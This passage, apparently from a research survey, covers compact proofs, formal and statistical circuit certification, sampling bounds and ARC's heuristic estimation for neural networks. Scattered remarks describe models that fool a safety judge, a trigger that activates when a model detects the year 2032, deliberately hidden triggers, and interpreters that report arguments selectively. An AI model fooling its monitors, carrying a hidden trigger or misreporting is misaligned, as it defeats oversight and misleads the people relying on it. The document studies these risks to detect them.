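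Inputs that the prover gives up on also weaken a bound on the loss more than a bound on accuracy. The sub-cubic proofs count a sequence as an error when another number is too close to the maximum, and each such sequence lowers the accuracy bound only by its share of the inputs. Its effect on the loss bound has no such limit. If the prover gives up on 5% of inputs and can only show that the right answer trails by at most 40 points there, those inputs alone add 2 or more to the upper bound on the average loss. Gross and colleagues note that the sub-cubic proofs would need an additional bound for these sequences.

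### When a set of prompts is small enough to enumerate

For ordinary text, no formula gives the probability of each group of inputs. If the inputs all follow a template, the prover can count the members of each group instead. For example, in prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it closely in GPT-2 small.

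Suppose the template allows 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of names, and either person can be the giver, so the template yields 9,900 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 7.92 million prompts. The theorem would be that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one on at least a given percentage of them. If each prompt has 14 tokens, brute force takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than five minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

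Even this overstates the length of the brute-force proof. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so prompts that begin the same way can share the work on their common beginning. This reduces the number of tokens-in-context to process from 111 million to about 17.5 million, and the time to about 43 seconds. The prover can do this without knowing anything about this particular network, so a proof can show understanding only if it takes less time than that.

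Few of the methods described so far would do so. The crosscoder proof could save computation here only with fewer than about 4,200 features, and even then its bounds would probably be vacuous. Enumeration becomes impractical as the template gains free slots. If each new slot near the end of the prompt has 100 options, one extra slot raises the time to about 70 minutes, two raise it to five days and three to more than a year. Enumerating the original template would take about four hours for a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token.

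For a template of this size, we can run all the prompts and get the exact answer, but the result covers only one phrasing. It gives no guarantee for "Mary and John were at the store when John handed a drink to", even if the network handles both sentences in the same way. A proof based on the network's mechanism could cover both, but only if it didn't rely on the template to limit the cases.

### A bound for a single attention head

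Another smaller target is a proof about one mechanism on all inputs. A good candidate is a two-layer mechanism that helps transformers continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head in the first layer marks "Potter" as the token that came after "Harry". At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer, known as an induction head, attends to the marked position and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

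Suppose the current token has occurred exactly once before. A theorem about the second head could guarantee how much attention it gives to the position after that earlier occurrence. If that position's attention score is at least g points higher than that of every other position, and there are k positions, its share of the attention is at least

1 / (1 + (k − 1) · e⁻ᵍ)

With 1,024 positions, a gap of 5 guarantees only 13% of the attention, while a gap of 10 guarantees 96%.

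To prove the gap, the prover can compute a table with a score for every pair of current token and marked token. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion entries and takes around 2 × 10¹² steps to compute, compared with the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ sequences it would help to cover. The prover then has to bound how much everything else the head reads, such as the tokens' positions and the output of other first-layer heads, can change the scores. If the table gives a gap of 13 and the rest can shift any score by at most 1.5, the guaranteed gap is 10. If the rest can shift a score by up to 4, the guaranteed gap falls to 5.

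This theorem is an illustration with invented numbers, but part of the mathematics exists. Gross and colleagues write that the theorems behind their cubic proof apply generally to tasks of retrieving one element from a sequence. They also cite a proof by Nichani and colleagues that training creates induction heads in a greatly simplified two-layer transformer. That proof concerns the training process, whereas proving the theorem here requires showing that one particular set of trained weights performs the task.

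A theorem like this would hold for any text with the right kind of repetition. But it wouldn't prove that the model predicts "Potter", because the other heads and the MLPs could outweigh this head's contribution. In a deep model, the head's input would also depend on many earlier layers, and the prover would have to bound the effect of all of them.

### Circuits that verifiers can guarantee

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a guarantee for a continuous region of inputs. A circuit C in a network G passes if, for every input z in the region,

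‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

The bars denote the distance between the two outputs, and δ is the tolerance. The region is usually a set of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs, as in the local robustness theorems that standard verifiers prove.

Those verifiers accept only one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network that feeds the same input to both. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than δ.

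A second guarantee concerns the values given to the rest of the network. Setting them to zeros or averages is somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit that works with one choice may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the rest of the network could produce on some input in the region. This is a milder form of the pessimal ablation in compact proofs, because it excludes values that no input in the region could produce.

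They tested the method on vision models standard in the verification literature, with α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier. They report that circuits found by sampling stop agreeing with the network under even infinitesimal changes, while their own circuits come with a certificate. This is good evidence that ordinary circuit discovery can overfit to its test inputs. Like other local robustness results, it doesn't carry over directly to text.

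Hadad and colleagues also show that "the smallest circuit" can mean several things. In their example, six components each compute a value from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The first component gives x₂, the second and third give x₁, the fourth and fifth give 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the sixth always gives 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components give 1, so it always equals x₂.

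| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some single removal breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Every single removal breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Every removal of one or more breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | 1 |

Removing any one component from the circuit with components 1, 2 and 3 breaks it, so the circuit looks minimal. But components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing both leaves a circuit that still works. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and Hadad and colleagues use a condition of this kind to prove when their algorithms reach the stronger forms of minimality. In this example, a search can stop at five components, three, two or one for the same network, so size can be a misleading score for an explanation.

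The stronger forms take more checks. For a network with n components, the number of checks grows as log n for the weakest form, while local minimality can take up to about n². GPT-2 small has 156 components if we count each attention head and MLP layer as one, so the weakest form would take about eight checks and local minimality up to about 24,000. Each check is a full verification problem on a network and a copy of its circuit, which takes more computation than a forward pass. This gives a stronger guarantee than brute force on the sample inputs, but it doesn't shorten the proof.

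### Circuits certified by experiment

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical certificates instead of worst-case guarantees, so its method can handle much larger models. An experimenter runs interventions on the network until the evidence for a claim is strong enough, under a rule that limits the chance of certifying a false claim to a chosen level α.

The claims concern the size of a circuit. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt but replaces the activations of a few attention heads with those from a second prompt. If the output changes to the answer that fits the second prompt, those heads carried the answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads whose replacement changes the output in this way on more than a given share of prompt pairs, such as 90% or 95%.

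He and colleagues first computed exact success rates for GPT-2 small and five models of the same design on a restricted set of inputs. They used 2,048 pairs of indirect-object prompts and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, about 34 million combinations. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other models needed two each, although all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At the 95% threshold, models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three heads. Describing only what these models output would therefore miss a real difference in how they compute it.

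They then audited seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, they registered it and the number of interventions they expected it to take. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, as well as a mechanism behind refusals. Of the certificates, 89% fell within the predicted range.

According to the paper, a certificate takes at least log(1/α) / D* interventions on average. D* measures how well one intervention, on average, distinguishes the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. With α = 5% and D* = 0.01, for example, the minimum is about 300 interventions. If no intervention can distinguish the two networks, D* is zero and no amount of data is enough. For claims about circuit size, halving the gap between a circuit's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions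 needed.

These models are far larger than any for which someone has completed a compact proof, but the certificates establish much less than a proof does. A circuit that succeeds on 95% of prompt pairs may fail on the other 5% by any amount. The guarantee covers only the kind of prompts the experimenter drew, and a false claim can pass by chance. At an error level of 5%, 223 false claims would produce about 11 certificates on average. The certificates also show where the model carries the answer, but not how the heads compute it.

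### Whether explaining a slice saves anything

Gross told Filan that much interpretability research explains an interesting behaviour in a tiny part of the model on a tiny part of the training data. Running such an explanation takes about as much computation as running the model on the same few inputs, so it hardly compresses anything. On the indirect-object template, for example, an explanation that uses a fifth of the model on each prompt could shorten the proof at most fivefold, even if showing that the other four fifths don't matter added nothing to the proof.

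Gross had a related complaint about sparse autoencoders. A prover can use an autoencoder for one layer to divide the inputs into cases at that layer, but the autoencoder doesn't describe what happens before or after it. Researchers have begun to link features in different layers into circuits, but as far as he knew, most of this work showed which features are connected without giving the computation that connects them, which a prover needs. He was more hopeful about crosscoders and about a method from Apollo Research that splits a model's weights into parts, because both are meant to account for the whole network on the whole dataset.

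The objection is strongest when an explanation covers only some inputs, because checking a few thousand prompts by brute force takes seconds. It is weaker when an explanation covers only part of the network, such as the induction head, because a theorem about one head can cover all sequences. A prover could reuse that theorem in any larger proof about the same model. Whether this shortens the larger proof depends on how many heads have such theorems and how well the remaining errors combine, and nobody has tested this on a language model.

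A local bound can also settle a dispute about a mechanism, as the proofs about group operations did. Gross values research on small cases when it reveals a method of computation that nobody knew networks could use. He thinks interpretability is doing well at finding such methods, but much less well at establishing that a given network works in the proposed way.

### Changing the network to suit the prover

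One can also change the network instead of weakening the theorem. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress structureless noise. The potential gain is large because worst-case limits multiply. In the Max-of-K network, assuming the worst at every multiplication gives a noise limit of 97. If fine-tuning halved the leftover terms in each of the four matrices, the limit would fall by a factor of 16, to about 6. Getting a similar limit now, 5.7, requires multiplying three of the matrices together. The calculation assumes that the network would still work as well after fine-tuning, and Gross had no results to report.

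To address noise from circuits the network needs elsewhere, Gross suggested replacing random, nearly perpendicular directions with systematically chosen ones. A standard construction from coding theory shows how this could work. Each direction is a list of 529 numbers, arranged in a 23 by 23 grid. Every quadratic curve y = a + bx + cx², calculated modulo 23, passes through one cell in each of the 23 columns. The direction assigned to a curve has equal positive entries in those 23 cells and zeros elsewhere.

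There are 23³ = 12,167 such curves, and any two of them meet in at most two columns. The overlap between any two directions of length 1 is therefore at most 2/23, or about 0.087. This one-line argument replaces a check of 74 million pairs. The limit is also lower than random directions would typically achieve, since the closest pair among 12,167 random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlaps by about 0.2.

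The construction solves only part of the problem, because the overlaps can still add up. With 65 active features of strength 1, the worst-case disturbance to one of them is 64 × 0.087, or about 5.6 times the signal. The worst case stays below the signal only when 12 or fewer features are active. A network would also have to learn to use these directions without losing much performance. Training tends to produce meaningful angles between related features, and these directions leave no room for them.

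Sparse weights reduce the worst case in another way. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. At the same training loss, the circuits they found for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

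Gao and colleagues wanted circuits that people can read, and they tested them by mean ablation, not by proof. But sparsity should also make proofs easier. When a unit adds up 768 terms with random signs, the worst-case sum is about 28 times the typical sum, but with four terms it is only twice the typical sum. Over a product of twelve matrices, this reduces the accumulated gap from a factor of around 10¹⁶ to around 2,000. The remaining gap is still large, but other improvements could conceivably close it.

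Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A company would be unlikely to use that much computation for a general-purpose model, though it might for a small component with a critical job.

Bilinear layers change the non-linear step instead. Instead of applying a function such as ReLU, a bilinear layer computes two lists of numbers from the input and multiplies them entry by entry. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs. If the input is a combination of features with strengths uᵢ, the output is exactly

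Σ uᵢ · uⱼ · B(i, j)

where B(i, j) depends only on the pair of features. The prover can compute it once per pair and never has to consider triples or on-off patterns within the layer. For the crosscoder proof, this would replace an error limit with an exact calculation.

Using bilinear layers seems to do little harm to performance. Shazeer, a researcher at Google, found in 2020 that transformers with bilinear layers reached a slightly lower loss than transformers of the same size with ReLU layers. But bilinear layers help a prover less in deeper networks, because each additional layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together. Two layers in a row involve products of four inputs, and twelve involve products of 4,096. Attention and normalisation would also remain as non-linear steps.

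Mixture-of-experts models are the only one of these designs that companies already use at full scale. Their brute-force proof is shorter, but this only lowers the baseline and doesn't make the model easier to understand. The choice of experts may also add cases that a proof must cover. DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token in most of its layers, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations per layer. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny error in the activations can send the token to a different expert, so a prover can't assume that small errors have small effects.

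Gross thinks researchers might be able to get proofs about deployed models where the stakes are extremely high and people will accept the drawbacks of changing the model. He would fine-tune and simplify the model to match whatever interpretation researchers already have. He also suggested having an AI system write a program from scratch that follows the same principles as the model but is easier to reason about.

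For most critical systems, Gross would go further and leave the language model out. A model could write ordinary code for the task, and the theorem would be about that code. Proofs about software need 10 to 100 lines for every line of the program, so verifying Linux, which has 30 million lines, might take between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof. Gross believes AI systems could write most of them. Filan objected that aeroplanes still have pilots and control towers still have people in them, presumably because nobody can write a program that does those jobs as well. If the same is true of other critical tasks, the best available system may still be one that is hard to prove things about. Gross agreed that this was plausible.

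### Which statement is worth proving

How useful a proof is depends on what it proves. Filan told Gross that he couldn't see how a bound on a model's average loss would help with the two problems he considers hardest: a model may give answers that look good but aren't, and it may do something catastrophic on a rare input that nobody has found.

Average loss can hide rare failures just as average accuracy can. Suppose someone proves that a model's average loss on a billion tokens is within 0.01 of a target. The total excess loss could then be as much as 10 million. A 100-token passage on which the model's predictions were disastrously wrong, with an excess loss of 10 on each token, would add 1,000 to that total, so the bound could still hold if there were 10,000 such passages.

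Gross's first answer was to widen the distribution and change the score. The theorem could cover sequences drawn uniformly at random up to some length, which include far more than any training set. A second model would score each output, for instance by whether it contains instructions for making a bomb. Gross doesn't think this model has to be very trustworthy, because he uses its score only as a rough proxy for safety.

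Widening the distribution doesn't help much if the theorem is still about an average, because almost every random sequence of tokens is gibberish. A model could fail on every readable prompt and still have an average score that rounds to 100%. The prover would have to show that there are no exceptions at all, or give readable prompts much more weight, which brings back the problem of describing ordinary text. The claim that there are no exceptions may also be false. Neural networks that classify text or images usually make mistakes on some strange inputs, and with so many sequences, the judge would probably flag some harmless output by mistake. The proof would also have to cover both the model's computation and the judge's.

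Gross's second answer is that the proof could be more useful than the theorem. A very short proof that a model's outputs look safe to the judge has to identify the main reasons why they look safe. People, or an automated translator, could read such a proof and see whether the outputs look safe because they are safe or because the model fools the judge. He relies on a general link between compression and generalisation, by which a short enough explanation of a weak property should also reveal much about the stronger property we care about.

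Gross compared this to proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could also make it print, so a proof of this seemingly trivial property rules out all such attacks. He added that a weaker result, such as a proof that unwanted printing is very rare, would not rule them out.

The browser example works because any serious break-in would also let the attacker violate the trivial property. It is hard to find such a property for a language model. A model can give subtly bad advice without being able to produce a bomb recipe, so we learn little about its advice by proving that it never produces one. Learning from the proof itself is more promising, but only if the proof is short enough to understand.

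Filan doubted it could be, since a very capable system presumably solves problems by searching hard for answers, and any good explanation would have to include that search. Gross replied that a loop is a short program that runs a long computation, so a short description of the search wouldn't make the proof short. If a compact proof did exist for such a system, finding it would require a much better general understanding of optimisation than anyone has today. Filan said this made him more pessimistic about getting such proofs, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

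## Sampling and heuristic estimates in place of proof

If nobody can find a short proof about a language model, we may still be able to answer some of the same questions with weaker kinds of evidence. The simplest method is to run the model on randomly chosen inputs and count its mistakes.

### What a random sample settles

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from the distribution we care about and score each answer as right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the sample makes the network look much better than it is:

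P(measured accuracy − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of one in a million, we need exp(−0.0002n) = 10⁻⁶. Taking logarithms gives n = 13.8 / 0.0002, or about 69,000 inputs. That sample size protects only against overestimating the accuracy. To cover errors in both directions, we need about 72,500 inputs.

The formula doesn't depend on the network, so 69,000 inputs are enough for ten parameters or a trillion, although each run takes longer on a larger network. With GPT-2 small, 69,000 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about three minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Halving the error quadruples the number of inputs needed, but lowering the failure probability to one in a trillion only doubles it. Estimating loss takes more samples than estimating accuracy because loss has a wider range. If we cap the loss on each text at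 20, the same precision takes 400 times as many texts, or about 28 million.

For the four-number Max-of-K networks, a sample of 69,000 would typically guarantee an accuracy of about 98.9%, while the cubic proof guarantees 95.3%. The proof takes less computation to check, with 2²⁵ operations against roughly 2³⁹ for the sample, but even the sample takes only a few seconds.

A proof is therefore a poor way to find a network's average performance if that is all someone wants to know. It removes the one-in-a-million chance of an unlucky sample, which is rarely the main worry. A proof has to be useful for something else, either measuring understanding, since sampling requires none, or ruling out events too rare to turn up in a sample.

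### What it leaves open

If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it succeeds on all of n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n successes and no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 69,000 successes, that is one in 23,000. A model with that failure rate that answers a billion requests a day could still fail on 43,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a billion, we would need three billion samples.

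The inputs may also change after the test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The triggering inputs might be extremely rare in today's samples and common later.

A proof isn't automatically better than sampling at guarding against rare failures. The bound of 95.3% leaves failure possible on up to 4.7% of inputs, about a thousand times the share that a sample of 69,000 inputs without a failure would leave. A proof protects against rare failures only if its bound on the dangerous cases is nearly perfect, and such bounds are the hardest to get.

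### Assuming independence by default

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, is developing a third option. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, since nothing suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved it. ARC wants to make estimates that assume no structure by default, and revise them whenever someone points out structure.

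Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the default rule. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

The 1,228 odd primes below 10,000 show how this differs from a worst-case bound. We assign +1 to each prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 to each that leaves 3, then add the values. If we know only the size of the terms, the sum could be as far as 1,228 from zero. If we treat the signs as independent coin flips, the sum is typically about √1,228, or 35, from zero. The actual sum is −10, because 609 primes are of the first kind and 619 are of the second. The independence estimate is about the right size, while the worst-case bound is more than a hundred times too large. The same thing happens with the structureless noise in a network's weights.

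The default can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit of logic gates that outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each of these values is 1 for 3/8 of the inputs. If they were independent, the circuit would output 1 for 30/64 of the inputs, or 47%. But the two values share an input and usually agree, so the true figure is 25%. An argument based on the shared input should lower the estimate.

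A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. ARC illustrates the idea with a sum of twenty unknown digits. With no arguments, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. If two arguments show that the first two digits are 5 and 4, the estimator uses those values and keeps 4.5 for the other eighteen. A proof checker gives no answer until it has a complete proof.

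Arguments less tidy than this are difficult to combine. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate for X + Y should equal the sum of its separate estimates for X and Y, and its estimates should agree with anything that has been proved. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties.

### Why there should be something to find

This approach depends on ARC's belief that if a network's behaviour is too regular to be due to chance, there is a reason for it that someone could write down, even if there is no proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states this as the no-coincidence principle, which holds that for every mathematical expression, there is a heuristic argument that adequately explains it.

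ARC's researchers have also proposed a precise version about circuits, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. A reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits, for example, has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, one output in 1,024 ends in ten zeros, so around a thousand of those million inputs should give such an output. If none does, it can hardly be an accident. The conjecture, stated for circuits of any size, is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this strange behaviour when given the right short piece of advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

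If something like this is true of neural networks, there is a short explanation for whatever a network has learned to do. Harmless noise needs no explanation, because it does what the default assumption predicts. This is compatible with the conjecture by Gross and colleagues that there is often no short *proof* that errors stay small. If both conjectures are true, a network that we understand as well as anyone could will sometimes score badly on proof length.

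### Surprise accounting

ARC's way of scoring an explanation is to ask how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts how often the explanation relied on something that happened to work out, such as a sign being positive when it could have been negative. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given only the explanation. It converts probabilities to bits in the same way as the two-part code.

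The worked example in ARC's 2024 post is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. One half of the circuit computes a value from the inputs using seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The other half does the same with a different arrangement of gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The problem is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

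| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs take 256 bits to describe. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output now has a probability of 0.75 and takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and raises the probability only to 0.78, which saves about as many bits as the description uses. The last seven bits specify that one half of the circuit is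 the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always TRUE, so the outputs take no further bits to describe.

ARC also proposes a test for whether to keep looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect one. In this example, the designer chose one half of the circuit at random and built the other half to negate it, so there is no further structure unless some arose by accident. By the same standard, if a network has only memorised a list of facts, a lookup table can be the best explanation of what it does.

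ARC compares the two terms to proof length and the tightness of a bound. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits and adds them, so it can rank a short, loose explanation against a long, tight one, which the proof measure often can't do. It can also score explanations that aren't proofs, such as the one in the second row of the table, which removes more than half of the surprise.

A description of the circuit's outputs alone could be "always TRUE". Surprise accounting scores explanations of why *these gates* produce those outputs, and in this respect it is closer to the proof measure.

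But like description length, it depends on what we consider possible beforehand. The final OR takes one bit only because ARC assumes that each gate could have been an AND or an OR. With three possible types of gate, it would take about 1.6 bits. This hardly matters for a circuit, but nobody has agreed on what a language model's weights could have been.

### Estimating rare outputs

The first tests on language models concerned events too rare to find by ordinary random sampling. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would give a particular token as their top prediction on random inputs. They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. For example, if the search makes an input a thousand times more likely to appear, each success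 on it counts as a thousandth of a success. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's final scores and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region where the rare token has the highest score.

Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get more from studying a model's internals, because importance sampling works mainly by finding examples. But a search can miss a trigger that works like a password, because nearly correct guesses give no sign that they are close. Hilton argues that methods that examine the model's internals are more promising for such cases.

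In 2025, ARC adopted a more demanding standard, the matching sampling principle, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. If sampling runs the network 1,000 times, for example, the estimator gets about the same amount of computation, and its average squared error must be no larger than that of the sample.

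The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that its estimates are based on the structure of the network instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition but gives an illustration. Suppose an uninformative argument gives an estimate of 0 for the network's average output, and the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that we check. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects only those hundred inputs and keeps 0 for the rest, because it has no structural evidence that the others are similar.

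Matching sampling on average performance would not be very useful in itself. ARC expects heuristic estimates to do better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, especially for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. We can then estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

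However, ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as the estimator can use it. Success by this standard would show that an algorithm had captured the network's structure, but it wouldn't measure how well any person understands the network.

### Trained networks with a few parameters

So far, the results for trained networks cover only very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a short list of internal values. Three of them show how quickly the problem becomes harder.

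| Parameters | Numbers in the input | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much better |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes |

In the 10-parameter network, the difference between the two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in each of several regions of the input plane. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the two coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the remaining two, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs only when the inputs are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

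ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 from comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 11 from each of the two near-equalities. Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

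The method goes through the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially as the input gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC kept the number of checks down by exploiting approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers instead looked for meaningful features and found internal values that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one position is left out. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

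The researchers still couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy this way. They had explained 5 of its 16 internal units, but the other 11 are densely connected, and they didn't know how the approximation errors combine. This is a warning for interpretability in general, because they had found a good algorithm for the task and some of its parts in the network, and were still far from explaining why the network is right 95.3% of the time and not 80%. ARC presented the network as an open challenge and wrote that an estimate that matched sampling would be a major breakthrough.

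ARC has had more success with the Max-of-K transformer. Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC says the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Much of the gap between the proved bounds and the true accuracy in these networks therefore seems to come from requiring a guarantee rather than from a lack of understanding.

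### Large networks with random weights

For much larger networks, there are results only when the weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks before any training. (This is Wilson Wu, who also led the proofs about group operations, not Gabriel Wu.) The task is to estimate the average of each output, for a network's particular weights, over random inputs from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

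The method tracks a summary of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. At the first layer, each unit's input is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 under the usual choice of random weights. From this we can calculate that the unit's average output after a ReLU is about 0.56.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian or independent. The method therefore tracks quantities called cumulants, up to a maximum order K. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones describe how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. For wide networks of a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, but raising K by one makes the computation take about n times as long.

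Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error when high precision is required. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, in the limit of large width. Because it gives no guarantee for any particular width, they also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. They found the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs, and repeated the test with five sets of random weights.

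With two hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The largest network for which Wu and colleagues report a specific advantage therefore has four hidden layers and 327,680 weights. Among trained networks, the clear win in AlgZoo is for a network with 10 parameters.

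The advantage is also in the number of operations, not necessarily in running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarises the results, notes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling on real hardware because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them.

The results on rare events are perhaps more important. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer network so that it outputs 1 if a certain value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of a rare event. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs gives almost no information about events rarer than about one in 5,695. The estimator's typical error was under 30% even for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than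 one in 5,695.

The method works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in them. Training can build up specific high-order relationships among units, and a method that drops these will miss what the network has learned. ARC compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Since every network starts out random, the remaining step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

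### When an estimate is wrong or someone games it

An estimate without a guarantee can be badly wrong even when the argument for it seems sound. Christiano and colleagues show this with the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we treat the relevant events as independent, we would predict that the equation almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers. It has none, for a subtle reason that mathematicians found long after they first studied it. By the same argument, we would correctly predict that there are probably no solutions for higher powers, and nothing in the calculation shows which prediction is wrong.

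Estimates of rare events are especially vulnerable to such mistakes. In the example of three independent faults, the estimate was 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that causes all three faults at once. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher, even though the trigger hardly changes the probability of each fault. Someone who planted the trigger deliberately would also have a reason to hide the structure that reveals it.

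Selective reporting of true statements can also bias a heuristic estimate. Suppose that 100 valid considerations each shift the estimate of a network's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. An automated interpreter that reports only the favourable ones raises the estimate by five points. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually succeed, which is a serious problem if the aim is to grade automated interpreters. A proved bound stays valid no matter how selectively someone chose the argument.

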